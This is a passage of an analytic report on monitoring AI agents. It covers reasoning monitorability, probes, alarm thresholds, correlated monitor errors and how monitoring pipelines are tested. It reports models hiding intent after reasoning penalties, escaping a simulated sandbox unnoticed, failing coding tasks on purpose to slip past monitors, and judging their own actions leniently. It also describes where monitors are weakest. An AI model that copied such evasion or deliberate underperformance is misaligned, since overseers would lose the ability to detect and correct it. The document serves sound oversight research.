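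Control is only a rough guide to monitorability. *The First Few Tokens Matter* found that the relationship between the two across 12 models depended on the form of control and the monitoring test researchers chose. A model may be able to avoid a subject but have no reason to. Readability is a separate problem. AISI could generally understand Astra's raw reasoning, but found it more compressed than that of earlier models, with more unclear phrases.

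Training can break the link between a model's reasoning and its behaviour. OpenAI's 2025 study of reward hacking found that penalising models for bad thoughts during training led them to hide their intent. The penalty is tempting because it stops the monitor's alarms, but the models may still be cheating. Guan and colleagues say OpenAI therefore aims to avoid putting strong training pressure on the reasoning.

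It may be possible to train for monitorability in a safer way. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, reward a model when its reasoning helps a reader predict its output. Their method uses no monitor, so the model gets no direct reward for deceiving one. They tried it on three models whose reasoning had become less monitorable, one of them through training against a monitor, and monitorability improved in all three. However, they knew what had made each model less monitorable, whereas people still disagree about the cause in Astra's case.

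Some of the disagreement is about the model's design. Astra uses recurrent depth, a technique in which a model repeats some of its internal computation before producing the next piece of text, so it can do more of its thinking without writing it down. OpenAI says that Astra uses only a little recurrent depth, that the effect on monitorability was minimal, and that monitorability declined mainly because the model is more intelligent. *Astra is hard to monitor* replies that the decline is too far out of line with earlier trends for greater ability to fully explain it.

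OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) supports parts of both views. Models that predicted text better could do more without written reasoning, as could models with certain design changes. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models could increase a model's control over its reasoning. OpenAI expects models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent. If so, developers can slow the decline by avoiding designs and training methods that make monitoring harder, but this may not stop it.

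Outside researchers had expected this. In May 2026, *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues) drew on 25 expert interviews and other evidence to assess how oversight of AI was likely to change. By December, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reported that many of the properties that make AI systems monitorable were weakening, some faster than AISI had anticipated.

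Monitoring only a model's actions is not a secure fallback. In another AISI test, models tried to leave a simulated closed environment while a monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. 凤凰网 reports that in the least protected version of the environment, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without an alert in 45% of the attempts it made, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The model refused in 64% of all runs, so undetected escapes made up about 16% of the total. AISI tested a pre-release version of the model with its safeguards switched off. The monitor caught nearly all of the escapes that required the most complicated actions.

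### How OpenAI accidentally graded reasoning

A developer can accidentally put training pressure on a model's reasoning. In reinforcement learning, a language model called a grader often scores each attempt at a task, and the score helps determine the reward. When OpenAI trained several of its models, some graders received the model's reasoning along with its work. OpenAI discovered this after it built software to detect the error and ran it on past training. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* is the best public account of the evidence. Redwood, an AI safety research group, read an early draft of OpenAI's report and discussed it with the company.

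OpenAI concluded that the error was unlikely to have substantially affected monitorability. Its main evidence was that access to the reasoning made no easily measurable difference to the graders' scores, and that the models' monitorability scores stayed fairly constant during the affected stages of training. OpenAI repeated the training of GPT-5.4 Instant and found no effect on the score, but did not do so for the larger GPT-5.4 Thinking.

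Redwood's reviewer mostly agreed. The evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the reviewer would otherwise have had about releasing the affected models. It ruled out a large effect, which had been a realistic possibility.

The reviewer was still unsure whether training had small effects on rare statements. OpenAI used the affected grader on 1.5% of GPT-5.4 Thinking's attempts. If the model wrote that it wanted power in one in 1,000 of those attempts, and the grader penalized it for this, that would be about 15 attempts in every million (the review gives a figure ten times higher, apparently because of an arithmetic error). The model could learn to stop mentioning the goal without otherwise changing its reasoning, and the monitorability score would stay the same. The reviewer estimated a chance of perhaps 3% that training had suppressed statements of this general kind.

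A monitor might still work in that case, because a harmful plan would probably appear in the model's reasoning when the model acted on it. But developers would learn less about the model's goals beforehand, so they might release a model they would otherwise have investigated and use its output to train later models.

OpenAI tried to find out how much pressure is too much by deliberately grading reasoning in experiments. All but one of these experiments had more affected samples than any released model. The reviewer found this convincing for the traits OpenAI had tested, such as how confident the reasoning sounded, but thought rare admissions of bad goals might respond differently. The total amount of training also mattered a great deal. Even a tiny fraction of OpenAI's training could exceed all the training in most published experiments, but the company keeps the total secret for commercial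 reasons.

How convincing the case is therefore depends on how much the reader trusts OpenAI. The reviewer found it very reasonable when assuming that the missing facts were favourable, but not at all convincing when assuming that the company had chosen its evidence to persuade. OpenAI added answers to the reviewer's most important questions before publishing.

Anthropic had made a similar mistake, exposing the reasoning in 8% of reinforcement learning episodes for three Claude models. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* notes that the company's risk report did not rely much on monitoring reasoning, so the mistake damaged its safety case less than it might have damaged OpenAI's. Redwood's review of OpenAI's case warns against focusing only on this kind of error. A model can also inherit uninformative reasoning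 from an older model whose output it learns from, and rewards for good answers can change the reasoning even when no grader reads it.

### Reading internal activations

If a model can think without writing its reasoning down, developers may need to look at its internal states. Each layer of the model produces a long list of numbers, called activations, and a probe is a small classifier that takes these numbers as input. The simplest kind multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and a constant, and raises a flag if the total passes a threshold. The model has already computed the activations, so running a probe on every step takes very little extra computation.

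Developers find the weights by collecting activations from many cases they have labelled harmful or harmless, then adjusting the weights until the totals separate the two groups. The probe's main advantage over a monitor that reads the reasoning is that it does not need the model to state its purpose in words.

Evidence about how well probes work in practice is limited and mixed. Bakker and Anwar found that their training method made both probes and monitors that read reasoning better at predicting unsafe responses, which suggests that a developer may not have to choose between the two. But the forum post on OpenAI's newer monitoring reported weaker results on larger models and harder tasks, where a substitute for written reasoning would be most useful. In September 2026, OpenAI listed activation monitoring among the alternatives it was investigating, and it later described probes as one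 layer of its monitoring system.

Like other trained classifiers, probes depend on known examples. Nobody has a large collection of cases in which an advanced model secretly pursued its own goals, so developers would have to use synthetic ones, for instance by instructing a model to lie. The probe might then learn to detect that the model is following an instruction to lie, and miss lies the model tells without being instructed to. It might also learn the subject matter of the examples. If most of the harmful examples involved passwords and most of the harmless ones did not, a probe could score well in testing by detecting passwords. Retraining the model can also change its activations, so developers need to retest old probes on each new version.

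A probe's result is also hard for a person to review, because it is a score, such as 0.93, with no text to check. If a monitor quotes a sentence in which an agent plans to loosen a test, a reviewer can read the sentence in context and disagree with the monitor. Probes are therefore better suited to choosing which transcripts to examine closely than to providing evidence of wrongdoing.

### What a regulator can ask for

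A regulator can start by asking what pressure training has put on the model's reasoning. A company's general assurance that it does not train on reasoning would not be enough, because OpenAI and Anthropic both did so by accident. The company should say which graders had access to reasoning, in what share of the training, how it checked this, and whether the model was trained on the output of another model that was affected. It should also disclose design changes that let the model do more reasoning without writing it down. A regulator that can receive commercial secrets in confidence could also ask for the total amount of training, which Redwood's reviewer needed and OpenAI could not publish.

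Regulators also need repeated measurements, because results can change greatly with a single new model, as they did from Sol to Astra. Comparisons between models are fair only if the company uses the same monitor and tests, and compares reasoning of similar length. The company should report results separately for monitors that receive the reasoning, the actions or both, and for models with and without instructions to evade the monitor. A single average could hide Astra's pattern, in which monitors caught every attack on the decoy but almost no deliberate failures.

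Organizations other than the developer should also run monitorability tests. OpenAI found that Astra scored lower on one such test when asked to be less monitorable, but seemed unable to score higher on request. A model that distorted its results would most likely gain by appearing more monitorable than it is, so Astra's apparent inability to raise its score is mildly reassuring, though future models may be able to do so.

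Some reporting already happens. OpenAI has promised to publish monitorability results with its new reasoning models as long as such monitoring remains an important part of its safety strategy. That condition would let the company stop reporting once it gave up on the method, which is when outsiders would most want to know. Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, reports that under the EU's code of practice, developers file with the AI Office the kind of evaluations that the 2025 position paper requested. Winter (2026), in *Suspicious Minds*, goes further, arguing that advances in AI capability must not come at the expense of people's ability to scrutinise it.

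A regulator should ask for the raw reasoning. Companies often give outsiders only summaries written by another model, which can omit important details. When AISI tested Astra through the ordinary user interface, up to 80% of the summaries were missing in long simulated cyberattacks. AISI warned that such gaps could undermine monitoring that depends on summaries, including its own. Companies may withhold raw reasoning to protect privacy and to keep competitors from using it to copy their models. An examiner could therefore spot-check the summaries against the raw reasoning on the company's premises, as with grouped usage data.

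## Setting the alarm threshold: rare events, false alarms and review time

A monitor usually produces a score, whether it reads an agent's actions, reasoning or activations, and someone has to decide how high a score raises a flag. A lower threshold catches more harmful sessions but also flags more harmless ones. Because harmless sessions are much more common, a small change in the false positive rate can affect reviewers' workload more than a large change in the detection rate.

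### How to calculate precision

If b is the base rate, d the detection rate and f the false positive rate, then the share of flagged cases that are harmful is:

precision = (b × d) / (b × d + (1 − b) × f)

The top of the fraction is harmful cases that the monitor flags, as a share of all cases. The bottom is all cases that the monitor flags, harmful or not, as a share of all cases.

Suppose a company's agents produce 1,000,000 transcripts a day and 10 of them are harmful. The monitor detects 90% of harmful transcripts and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. On an average day it flags 9 harmful transcripts and about 10,000 harmless ones, so its precision is 0.09%, or about one harmful transcript in every 1,100 flags. If a person spends 15 minutes on each flag, the company needs about 2,500 hours of review a day, which is full-time work for more than 300 people.

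Fifteen minutes is a guess and is probably too low for long agent sessions. Semafor reported that three outside investigators spent six days at OpenAI on an incident that had left about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. A million tokens is roughly 750,000 words, which would take a person about 50 hours to read. Reviewers of such sessions have to rely on searches and AI summaries, which can also miss things.

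Precision depends as much on the base rate as on the monitor. If 1,000 of the million transcripts were harmful instead of 10, the same monitor would have a precision of about 8%, roughly ninety times higher. The precision of monitoring at one company is therefore a poor guide to its precision at another.

Benchmarks exaggerate precision because they contain a much larger share of harmful cases than real traffic does. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, assembled about 6,200 agent transcripts, including 582 in which a user splits a harmful task into innocent-looking requests and 583 harmless counterparts. One monitor caught 94% of these harmful transcripts while flagging at most 10% of the harmless ones, which implies a precision of about 90% on the benchmark. With one harmful transcript in 100,000, as in the example above, its precision would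 be about 0.01%, and reviewers would receive 100,000 harmless transcripts a day.

Pramod and colleagues compare monitors by how much harm they catch when the false positive rate is at most 10%. A company with a million transcripts a day would need to know the detection rate at a false positive rate perhaps a thousand times lower. The monitor that performs best at 10% may not perform best at that lower rate.

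Some monitors could not get their false-alarm rate down to 10% at any threshold. The benchmark also tests prompt injection, in which malicious instructions are hidden in an email or other data to redirect the agent. In these tests, one monitor flagged 63% of the harmless transcripts even at the setting that raised the fewest alarms. The agent had read the malicious instruction and refused it, but the monitor judged the whole conversation and flagged it because of the instruction. A version that judged only the agent's current action caught 99.7% of the successful attacks while keeping false alarms within the 10% limit. A team looking for misbehaving agents can treat a refused attack as harmless, but a team looking for attackers would want to see it.

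### Choosing between missed harm and review time

With a stricter threshold, the monitor in the example might detect 60% of harmful transcripts and wrongly flag 0.01% of harmless ones. It would then flag 6 harmful transcripts and about 100 harmless ones a day, which would take about 26 hours to review. Precision would rise to nearly 6%, but the monitor would miss 4 harmful transcripts a day instead of 1.

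The lenient setting catches three more harmful transcripts but takes about 2,475 more hours of review, or 825 hours per additional catch. If reviewers cost $60 an hour, each additional catch costs about $50,000. That is far too much to spend on catching an agent that wasted some computing time, but a small amount for catching one that was copying an advanced model's weights to an outside server. It therefore makes sense to set separate thresholds for different kinds of harm, with the lowest ones for harm that is severe and hard to reverse.

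For a company with few reviewers, the hours available for review largely determine the threshold. With 40 hours a day, staff could review 160 transcripts. If they picked these at random from the lenient monitor's 10,000 flags, they would find about one harmful transcript a week. With the strict threshold, they could review every flag and find six a day, assuming they recognised the harm. Reviewing the lenient monitor's highest-scoring flags first would solve the problem of finding so few, but it amounts to setting a stricter threshold.

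Designers can also set the threshold with a formula that weighs false alarms against missed detections. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) describe probes that detect requests to Google's Gemini models for help with cyberattacks. They chose thresholds that minimised a weighted error, in which the false positive rate on ordinary requests counted ten times as much as the share of attacks missed. False alarms got more weight because attacks are rare.

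That weighting applies to error rates, and ordinary requests far outnumber attacks, so it doesn't mean that Google cares more about false alarms than attacks. If one request in 100,000 were an attack, the weighting would imply that missing one attack is about 10,000 times as bad as raising one false alarm. At one attack in 1,000 requests, the ratio would be about 100. A regulator could ask a company to state this ratio for each kind of harm, since it is much easier to argue about than a threshold of, say, 0.83.

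Ready-made classifiers also differ widely in how they trade missed attacks against false alarms. *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025) tested several on attempts to get past a model's safeguards. Granite-Guardian caught 95.2% of the attacks but wrongly flagged 64.5% of the harmless requests, while DeBERTa caught only 61% of the attacks. A buyer who compared only detection rates would choose Granite-Guardian, and might then find that it flagged most of their customers' harmless requests.

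### Adding a second filter

A second, more careful monitor can examine what the first one flags. In the example, the lenient monitor passes on 9 harmful and 10,000 harmless transcripts. If the second monitor also has a detection rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 1%, and its errors are unrelated to the first monitor's, about 8 harmful and 100 harmless transcripts remain.

| Set-up | Harmful transcripts caught, out of 10 | False alerts a day | Precision | Review hours a day |
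|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient threshold | 9 | 10,000 | 0.09% | 2,500 |
| Strict threshold | 6 | 100 | 5.7% | 26 |
| Lenient threshold and second filter | 8 | 100 | 7.5% | 27 |

The two monitors together catch two more harmful transcripts a day than one monitor with a strict threshold, for almost the same review time. The second monitor reads only 1% of the transcripts, so even if it cost twenty times as much per transcript as the first, it would add only a fifth to the computing bill.

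The same approach is practical at the volumes Anthropic reported earlier. Its monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts a week on one platform, which would take people 25,000 hours to review at 15 minutes each. People actually review about 50 of them, which would take about 12 hours. The time saved is worthwhile only if the filters rarely discard a harmful transcript.

### Published error rates and costs

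The best figures from live traffic concern classifiers that block dangerous requests. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's system for stopping people from extracting information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A probe checks every exchange and passes about 5.5% to a separate classifier, and the system then combines the two scores. In a December 2025 trial on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the system flagged 0.05% of requests. An earlier system, which Anthropic described in 2025, had flagged 0.38%.

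At a million requests a day, these rates would produce 500 and 3,800 flags. Some of the requests may have been dangerous, so these are not strictly false positive rates, but the difference is small if dangerous requests are rare. Part of the improvement comes from the choice of comparison. When Cunningham and colleagues built their own version of the older design, it flagged 0.073% of traffic, and two intermediate designs flagged slightly less than the final one. The final system's main advantages were its lower cost and greater resistance to attack.

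The 2025 system added 23% to the computing needed to run the model. The new one needs about a fortieth of the computing of the single classifier that Anthropic tried in between, and 3.5% of what Anthropic's own version of the 2025 design needed. If that version needed about as much computing as the published one, the new system adds less than 1%.

Most of the saving in compute comes from the initial check. In an intermediate design, a small language model screened all traffic and sent about a tenth of it to a larger one, and the small model used 77% of the total compute. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on a medium-sized model needs about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate model.

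Kramár and colleagues published error rates for several kinds of request. Their tests informed the probes Google now uses, which may differ from the ones in the paper.

| Result | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash as monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary coding requests wrongly flagged | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Harmless security questions wrongly flagged | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Short attacks missed | 8.6% | 8.6% |
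| Attacks that develop over several turns missed | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Attacks disguised in a narrative missed | 42.5% | 20.7% |

The probe cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as the language model. Sending Gemini 2.5 Flash the 8% of cases where the probe's output was least certain gave a lower overall error than using either alone, although the margins of uncertainty were wide.

False alarms affect some users far more than others. A security professional asking legitimate questions is about ten times as likely to trigger the probe as a programmer with an ordinary request, and nearly fifty times as likely to trigger the language model. An average over all traffic would hide this difference because few people ask security questions. These users may never notice if the system only sends flags to a reviewer, but if it blocks their requests, as Anthropic's does, they bear much of the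 burden of false alarms, which the company's review budget doesn't reflect.

### When monitors share errors

The calculation for the second filter assumed that the two monitors' errors were unrelated. Errors can also matter when a company runs two monitors side by side and reviews anything that either one flags. If each monitor misses a share m of harmful cases and the correlation between their misses is r, the share that both miss is:

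m² + r × m × (1 − m)

If two monitors each miss 10% of harmful cases and their errors are independent, both will miss 1% of harmful cases, or 10 in 1,000. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, both will miss 5.5%, or 55 in 1,000.

Correlated false alarms also weaken a second filter, because whatever makes one monitor flag a harmless transcript will often make the other flag it too. If the false alarms of the two monitors in the earlier example had a correlation of 0.5, about 5,050 of the 10,000 false alerts would pass the second filter instead of 100, and reviewers would need more than 1,250 hours a day.

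AI monitors can make the same mistakes because developers train them on similar text, often with similar methods, and sometimes build one from another. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more strongly correlated between models that shared a developer or base architecture, and between more accurate models. Replacing two mediocre monitors with two good ones may therefore reduce the number of errors but make the remaining ones more alike.

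Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured the effect in nine models from seven model families. Each model judged whether one sentence followed from or contradicted another, in 1,000 cases that 100 people had also labelled. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39, with a range from 0.16 to 0.60. A standard formula converts this into the number of independent judges that would provide the same information:

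effective number = k / (1 + (k − 1) × average correlation)

For nine judges, this gives about 2.2. With that average correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only about 2.6.

All nine models were wrong in 51 of the 1,000 cases, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case on average. Even when all nine agreed, they were right only 91% of the time. The majority vote was barely more accurate than the best single model on this set of sentences, and less accurate on two other sets. The exact correlation between the models' errors may not carry over to monitoring, because judging sentences is quite different from recognising sabotage, and some of the sentences were ambiguous enough for people to disagree about them.

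Other tasks show a similar pattern. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when several models got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best model alone scored 90.5%. On 98.4% of questions, at least one model was right, but the vote gave no way to tell which one.

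It is less clear whether buying monitors from different companies solves the problem. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) asked 15 small models for rough numerical estimates and found a correlation of 0.59 between different models' errors. Errors were not distinguishably more alike within a model family than across families, which contradicts the 2025 finding, at least for small models on this kind of task. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) warns against assuming that models are independent because they have different names or providers.

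That paper also describes a proof that correlations between pairs of models do not determine how often all of them fail together. For example, if three monitors each miss 10% of harmful cases and the misses of every pair have a correlation of 0.5, the share of harmful cases that all three miss could be anywhere from 1% to 5.5%. To find the actual figure, a company has to count the shared misses on cases with known answers.

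Agreement among the monitors cannot replace this count. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) points out that models reveal a failure when their wrong answers differ, but nobody notices when they all give the same wrong answer. Monitors that return only "harmful" or "harmless" always agree when they are all wrong, because each case has only one possible wrong answer.

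Contradictions in monitors' answers can reveal some shared errors without labelled cases. If several monitors all classify an action as authorised, then all classify it as unauthorised when the question is worded differently, each must have been wrong at least once. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) uses similar inconsistencies to calculate a minimum level of shared error. A low minimum does not show that shared error is low, because monitors that are consistently wrong produce no contradictions.

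*Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) found that models judged the same action more leniently when it appeared to be their own. The effect was largest for incorrect code and harmful computer actions, where accurate judgement matters most. A company that uses the same model as agent and monitor should at least present the transcript as someone else's work, though this wouldn't remove any blind spots the two share.

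Combining monitors that use different kinds of evidence seems better than adding more of the same kind. Cunningham and colleagues found that the scores of a probe and a separate classifier were less correlated than those of two separate classifiers, even though all were trained on similar data. Combining the probe with a small classifier also stopped more attacks than combining two classifiers, and used less compute.

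### What an absence of alerts shows

A company may report that it has looked for harmful behaviour and found none. How much this proves depends on how many transcripts it checked, how it chose them and how reliably the check works.

Suppose a company's reviewers read 30,000 random transcripts and find nothing harmful. If one transcript in 10,000 were harmful, the chance of drawing 30,000 harmless ones would be (1 − 1/10,000)^30,000, or about 5%. The company can conclude with 95% confidence that fewer than about one in 10,000 are harmful, provided its reviewers recognise every harmful transcript they read. If they recognise only half, the limit doubles to about one in 5,000. With a million transcripts a day, there could still be up to about 100 harmful ones daily under the first limit, or 200 under the second.

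If a check finds no harmful transcripts, the 95% upper limit on their share is about 3 divided by the number of transcripts checked, divided again by the fraction of harmful ones the check would catch. The true share could be much lower, or even zero. But in the running example, where 10 transcripts a day are harmful, a random sample of 30,000 would still contain none of them about three times in four. To bring the limit down to one in 100,000, reviewers would have to read 300,000 transcripts, which would take 75,000 hours at 15 minutes each.

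A monitor can check far more transcripts. If a monitor that detects 60% of harmful transcripts checks a million, and reviewers correctly dismiss every flag as a false alarm, the upper limit on the rate of harmful transcripts is about one in 200,000, or five a day. This is much lower than the limit from the random sample, but it depends on the 60% figure, which testers usually have to estimate from planted cases. The real detection rate may be far lower for some kinds of harm. OpenAI's monitor caught only 2.1% of the coding tasks that GPT-6 Astra failed on purpose while trying to avoid detection. At that rate, a million transcripts with no confirmed case could still include about 140 harmful ones, and if the monitor detected nothing, there would be no limit.

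These limits don't apply to activity the company doesn't monitor, or to a new model, which may behave differently. Companies seldom publish such limits. A participant in NIST's workshops told Rao and colleagues that recording the uncertainty in monitoring results was "extremely important and underappreciated, in fact, ignored".

### Errors over long tasks

McCann argues that even small gaps make monitoring inadequate for agents, because agents perform hundreds or thousands of actions per task. If a monitor covers 99% of actions, the chance that it misses at least one of n actions is 1 − 0.99^n, which is 63% for 100 actions and 99.996% for 1,000. McCann works for Mashin, which develops the kind of system the paper recommends instead.

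The arithmetic is correct, but it assumes that every action has the same 1% chance of escaping the monitor, independently of the others. Real gaps tend to cluster. If the monitor misses every action in 1% of sessions because some engineers run their agents on unlogged machines, the other 99% of sessions have no gaps, however long they are.

The formula also counts actions that the monitor does not examine, most of which are harmless. If one action in 10,000 were harmful and the gaps in monitoring fell at random, a task of 1,000 actions would have only about a one in 1,000 chance of containing an unexamined harmful action. A company that runs a million such tasks a day would still have about 1,000 of them with such an action, which could be too many.

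Assuming that a monitor's errors are independent can also make monitoring look better than it is. Suppose an agent has to take five suspicious steps to cause harm, and the monitor catches each step 60% of the time. If its errors are independent, it misses all five steps only about 1% of the time. If the errors share a cause, such as the monitor being unable to detect the agent's method, it could miss all five up to 40% of the time. An agent that deliberately looks for gaps could evade the monitor even more often by taking its harmful actions where the monitor is weakest.

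The compounding argument applies more strongly to false alarms, which McCann's calculation leaves out. If errors were independent, a monitor that wrongly flags 0.01% of harmless actions would flag about 9.5% of harmless sessions with 1,000 actions each. To flag only 0.01% of those sessions, it could wrongly flag only about one action in 10 million. False alarms in the same session probably have common causes, which would lower the 9.5% figure, but a threshold that works for short conversations may still produce far too many false alarms for agents that work all day.

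Monitors that check each step also tend to flag too early. A well-timed first flag comes after the agent's first harmful commitment and before the harm is complete. On the split-up tasks, the monitors that Pramod and colleagues designed to judge the agent's actions raised their first flag in that window in only 33% to 50% of the harmful transcripts. Most of the other first flags came earlier, often on preparatory steps that did no direct harm. A reviewer who sees only the transcript so far may reasonably dismiss such a flag.

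Direct tests suggest that the effect of length depends heavily on a monitor's design. Kramár and colleagues tried their probes on prompts averaging more than 900,000 tokens. One design missed 10% of short attacks but 88% of long ones, apparently because it averaged its scores over the whole text, so a brief harmful passage barely changed the result. Another, which relied on the highest scores anywhere in the text, wrongly flagged about 1% of short coding requests and 82% of long ones. The probe they selected uses averages over short stretches of text. On long prompts, it wrongly flagged 1.2% of harmless ones and missed 3% of attacks. A company can't infer these error rates from its monitor's performance on short sessions, so it needs to measure them separately for sessions of different lengths.

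## Testing whether a monitoring system works

To measure how often a monitor misses harm, a company needs sessions it already knows are harmful. Real ones are rare, and the company knows only about those that somebody has found. Testers therefore usually create synthetic test cases, which are transcripts made to contain harmful behaviour, and put them into the monitoring pipeline to see whether it catches them.

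### How to run a test

Testers begin by describing the behaviour precisely enough that two people would agree on whether a transcript contains it. "Misuse of credentials" is too vague, but "the agent logs in with another person's password without permission" is specific enough, and would cover the earlier case of the coding agent that found a colleague's password. Testers should also decide in advance what counts as success. For a stolen password, success might mean that someone who can lock the account hears about it within a day.

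Testers can build test cases by editing harmful steps into the record of a real session, asking a language model to write a whole transcript, or instructing an agent to misbehave in a closed environment and recording the session. Editing preserves the irrelevant detail of ordinary work, but testers have to make the later steps consistent with the inserted ones. An agent produces a consistent record, though it may refuse to misbehave or do so clumsily. Each harmful case also needs a similar harmless one. For example, a session in which an agent uses a colleague's password without permission could be paired with one in which the colleague has agreed to share it. Otherwise, a monitor could get a perfect score by flagging every log-in.

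The cases should then enter the pipeline at the same point as real transcripts and compete with real flags for the reviewers' time. Reviewers may know that tests take place, but not which cases are tests. Someone other than the reviewers needs a list of the planted cases so that nobody shuts down a real project because of one.

A test of the monitor alone can miss serious faults later in the pipeline. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a setting, meant only for internal use, that stopped Anthropic's filters from blocking dangerous requests. It also switched off logging, so flagged traffic "was not recorded or propagated to any review mechanisms". A test of the filter's accuracy would have found nothing wrong, but a planted case sent through the contractors' platform would have exposed the fault by never reaching a reviewer.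 Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 check every message people sent in the affected period. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, 757 of them from Anthropic's own teams.

Finally, the testers count how many cases the monitor flagged, how many reached a person and how many that person escalated, and they record the time at each stage. The limited number of reviewers makes this slow. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) describes a typical AI lab in which only tens of cases a week reach human review. If reviewers see 50 cases a week and planted cases make up a tenth of them, it takes ten weeks to put 50 planted cases in front of a person. The company may well have changed its monitor by then. Testers can run many more planted cases through the automated stages if they remove most of the remaining ones just before human review.

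### A worked example

Suppose 95% of harmful sessions reach the monitor, which flags 80% of those. A second filter keeps 70% of the flagged sessions, and reviewers escalate 90% of what they receive.

| Stage | Share that gets through | Harmful sessions left, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| The session reaches the monitor | 95% | 950 |
| The monitor flags it | 80% | 760 |
| The second filter keeps it | 70% | 532 |
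| A reviewer escalates it | 90% | 479 |

The pipeline as a whole catches 48% of harmful sessions. The company could truthfully announce a detection rate of 80%, but more than half of the harmful sessions would still lead to no action.

The breakdown also shows where to spend money. The second filter loses 228 harmful sessions, more than any other stage. Raising the share it keeps from 70% to 90% would bring the overall figure to 62%, while improving the monitor from 80% to 90% would bring it to only 54%. A company that tracked only its monitor's score would probably work on the monitor rather than the filter.

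These percentages can be multiplied only if each is measured on the cases that passed the previous stage. If testers gave the second filter a fresh set of cases instead of the ones the monitor had flagged, the pipeline could look worse than it is, because the monitor tends to flag the more obvious cases, which the filter is also more likely to keep. Following the same cases from start to finish avoids this. However, testers who put transcripts straight into the monitor skip the coverage stage and have to measure coverage separately.

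Delay can further reduce the share of harmful sessions that the pipeline catches in time. If a quarter of the escalations came too late to prevent the harm, that share would fall to 36%.

Pistillo and colleagues want companies to disclose an end-to-end measure of this kind, with particular attention to the human reviewers. They worry that a company may hand more of the review to AI while its staff become less able to catch what the AI misses. The 90% in the example covers only sessions that a monitor has already flagged, so it does not address that worry. To find out how well reviewers would do without the monitor, testers would have to give them unflagged transcripts, some of them harmful.

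A reviewer who sees the monitor's score before reading a flagged transcript may just agree with it. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) advises asking reviewers for an independent judgement before showing them an agent's recommendation. The same precaution makes sense for a monitor's score, at least during a test.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI have disclosed

In 2026, GovAI examined what AI companies had published about offline monitoring of their internal agents. It found that Anthropic and OpenAI both use synthetic attacks, which are test cases containing the kind of harmful action a misaligned model might take. Anthropic reports the rate at which its monitors flag these attacks, but not how many of them get through the later filters to a person. The reported rate corresponds to the 80% in the example.

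OpenAI reports that its monitor flags every transcript that employees have independently flagged. GovAI objects that this means little if employees catch only obvious misbehaviour. Suppose there are 100 harmful sessions, and employees report the 10 most obvious. A monitor that flags those 10 and 20 of the other harmful sessions catches everything employees reported, but only 30% of the harmful sessions. The comparison would give a fair estimate of the detection rate if employees were as likely to notice subtle cases as obvious ones, which seems unlikely.

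Serious cases can go unnoticed for months. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, Anthropic did not find a January incident until August, through a search that selected 9.2 million transcripts for closer review. Until then, testing a monitor against known cases would not have shown that it had missed this incident.

GovAI concludes that outsiders cannot judge the overall effectiveness of either company's offline monitoring from the published information. Four of its five recommendations are for figures that companies should report:

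| Figure to report | Value in the worked example |
|---|---|
| Share of model outputs monitored, for each type of deployment | 95% |
| Share of synthetic attacks that the pipeline sends to human review | 56% |
| Share of those that reviewers escalate | 90% |
| Time between an attack and its detection | Not specified |

The 56% figure is for the monitor and the second filter combined. An outsider could calculate the 48% from the top three figures without learning anything about how the monitor operates, so trade secrets are a weak reason for withholding those figures. GovAI also recommends that synthetic attacks resemble the attacks a real model might attempt, because otherwise the detection figures are not informative.

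Anthropic has since extended its offline monitoring to most other internal use of agents that run on its most advanced models, which should improve coverage. In October 2026, OpenAI described how it evaluates its monitoring with recorded incidents, simulated attacks and audits of current internal traffic. Audits are clearly better than employee reports if the auditors pick some sessions at random, because they can then find harm that neither the monitor nor the staff noticed. Companies can also invite outsiders to look for weaknesses that internal tests miss. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes a three-week exercise in which OpenAI did this.

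None of this replaces an end-to-end figure, which Pistillo and colleagues were still calling for in November 2026. Outside assessors working inside a company could measure it. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* proposes questions about coverage and accuracy, most of which a METR pilot has already addressed. The paper warns that also examining escalation and review may take longer and need a lot of computing power.

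### What a perfect score proves

A perfect test score has the same statistical limit as an absence of alerts. If a monitor catches all 50 test cases, the company can say with 95% confidence that the detection rate is at least about 94%, because a monitor with a 94.2% detection rate would catch all 50 about 5% of the time (0.942^50 ≈ 0.05).

Results in the middle of the range are less precise. If 24 of 50 planted cases end in escalation, the score is 48%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 34% to 63%. A company that scored 48% last year and 56% this year, with 50 cases each time, would have little evidence that its pipeline had improved.

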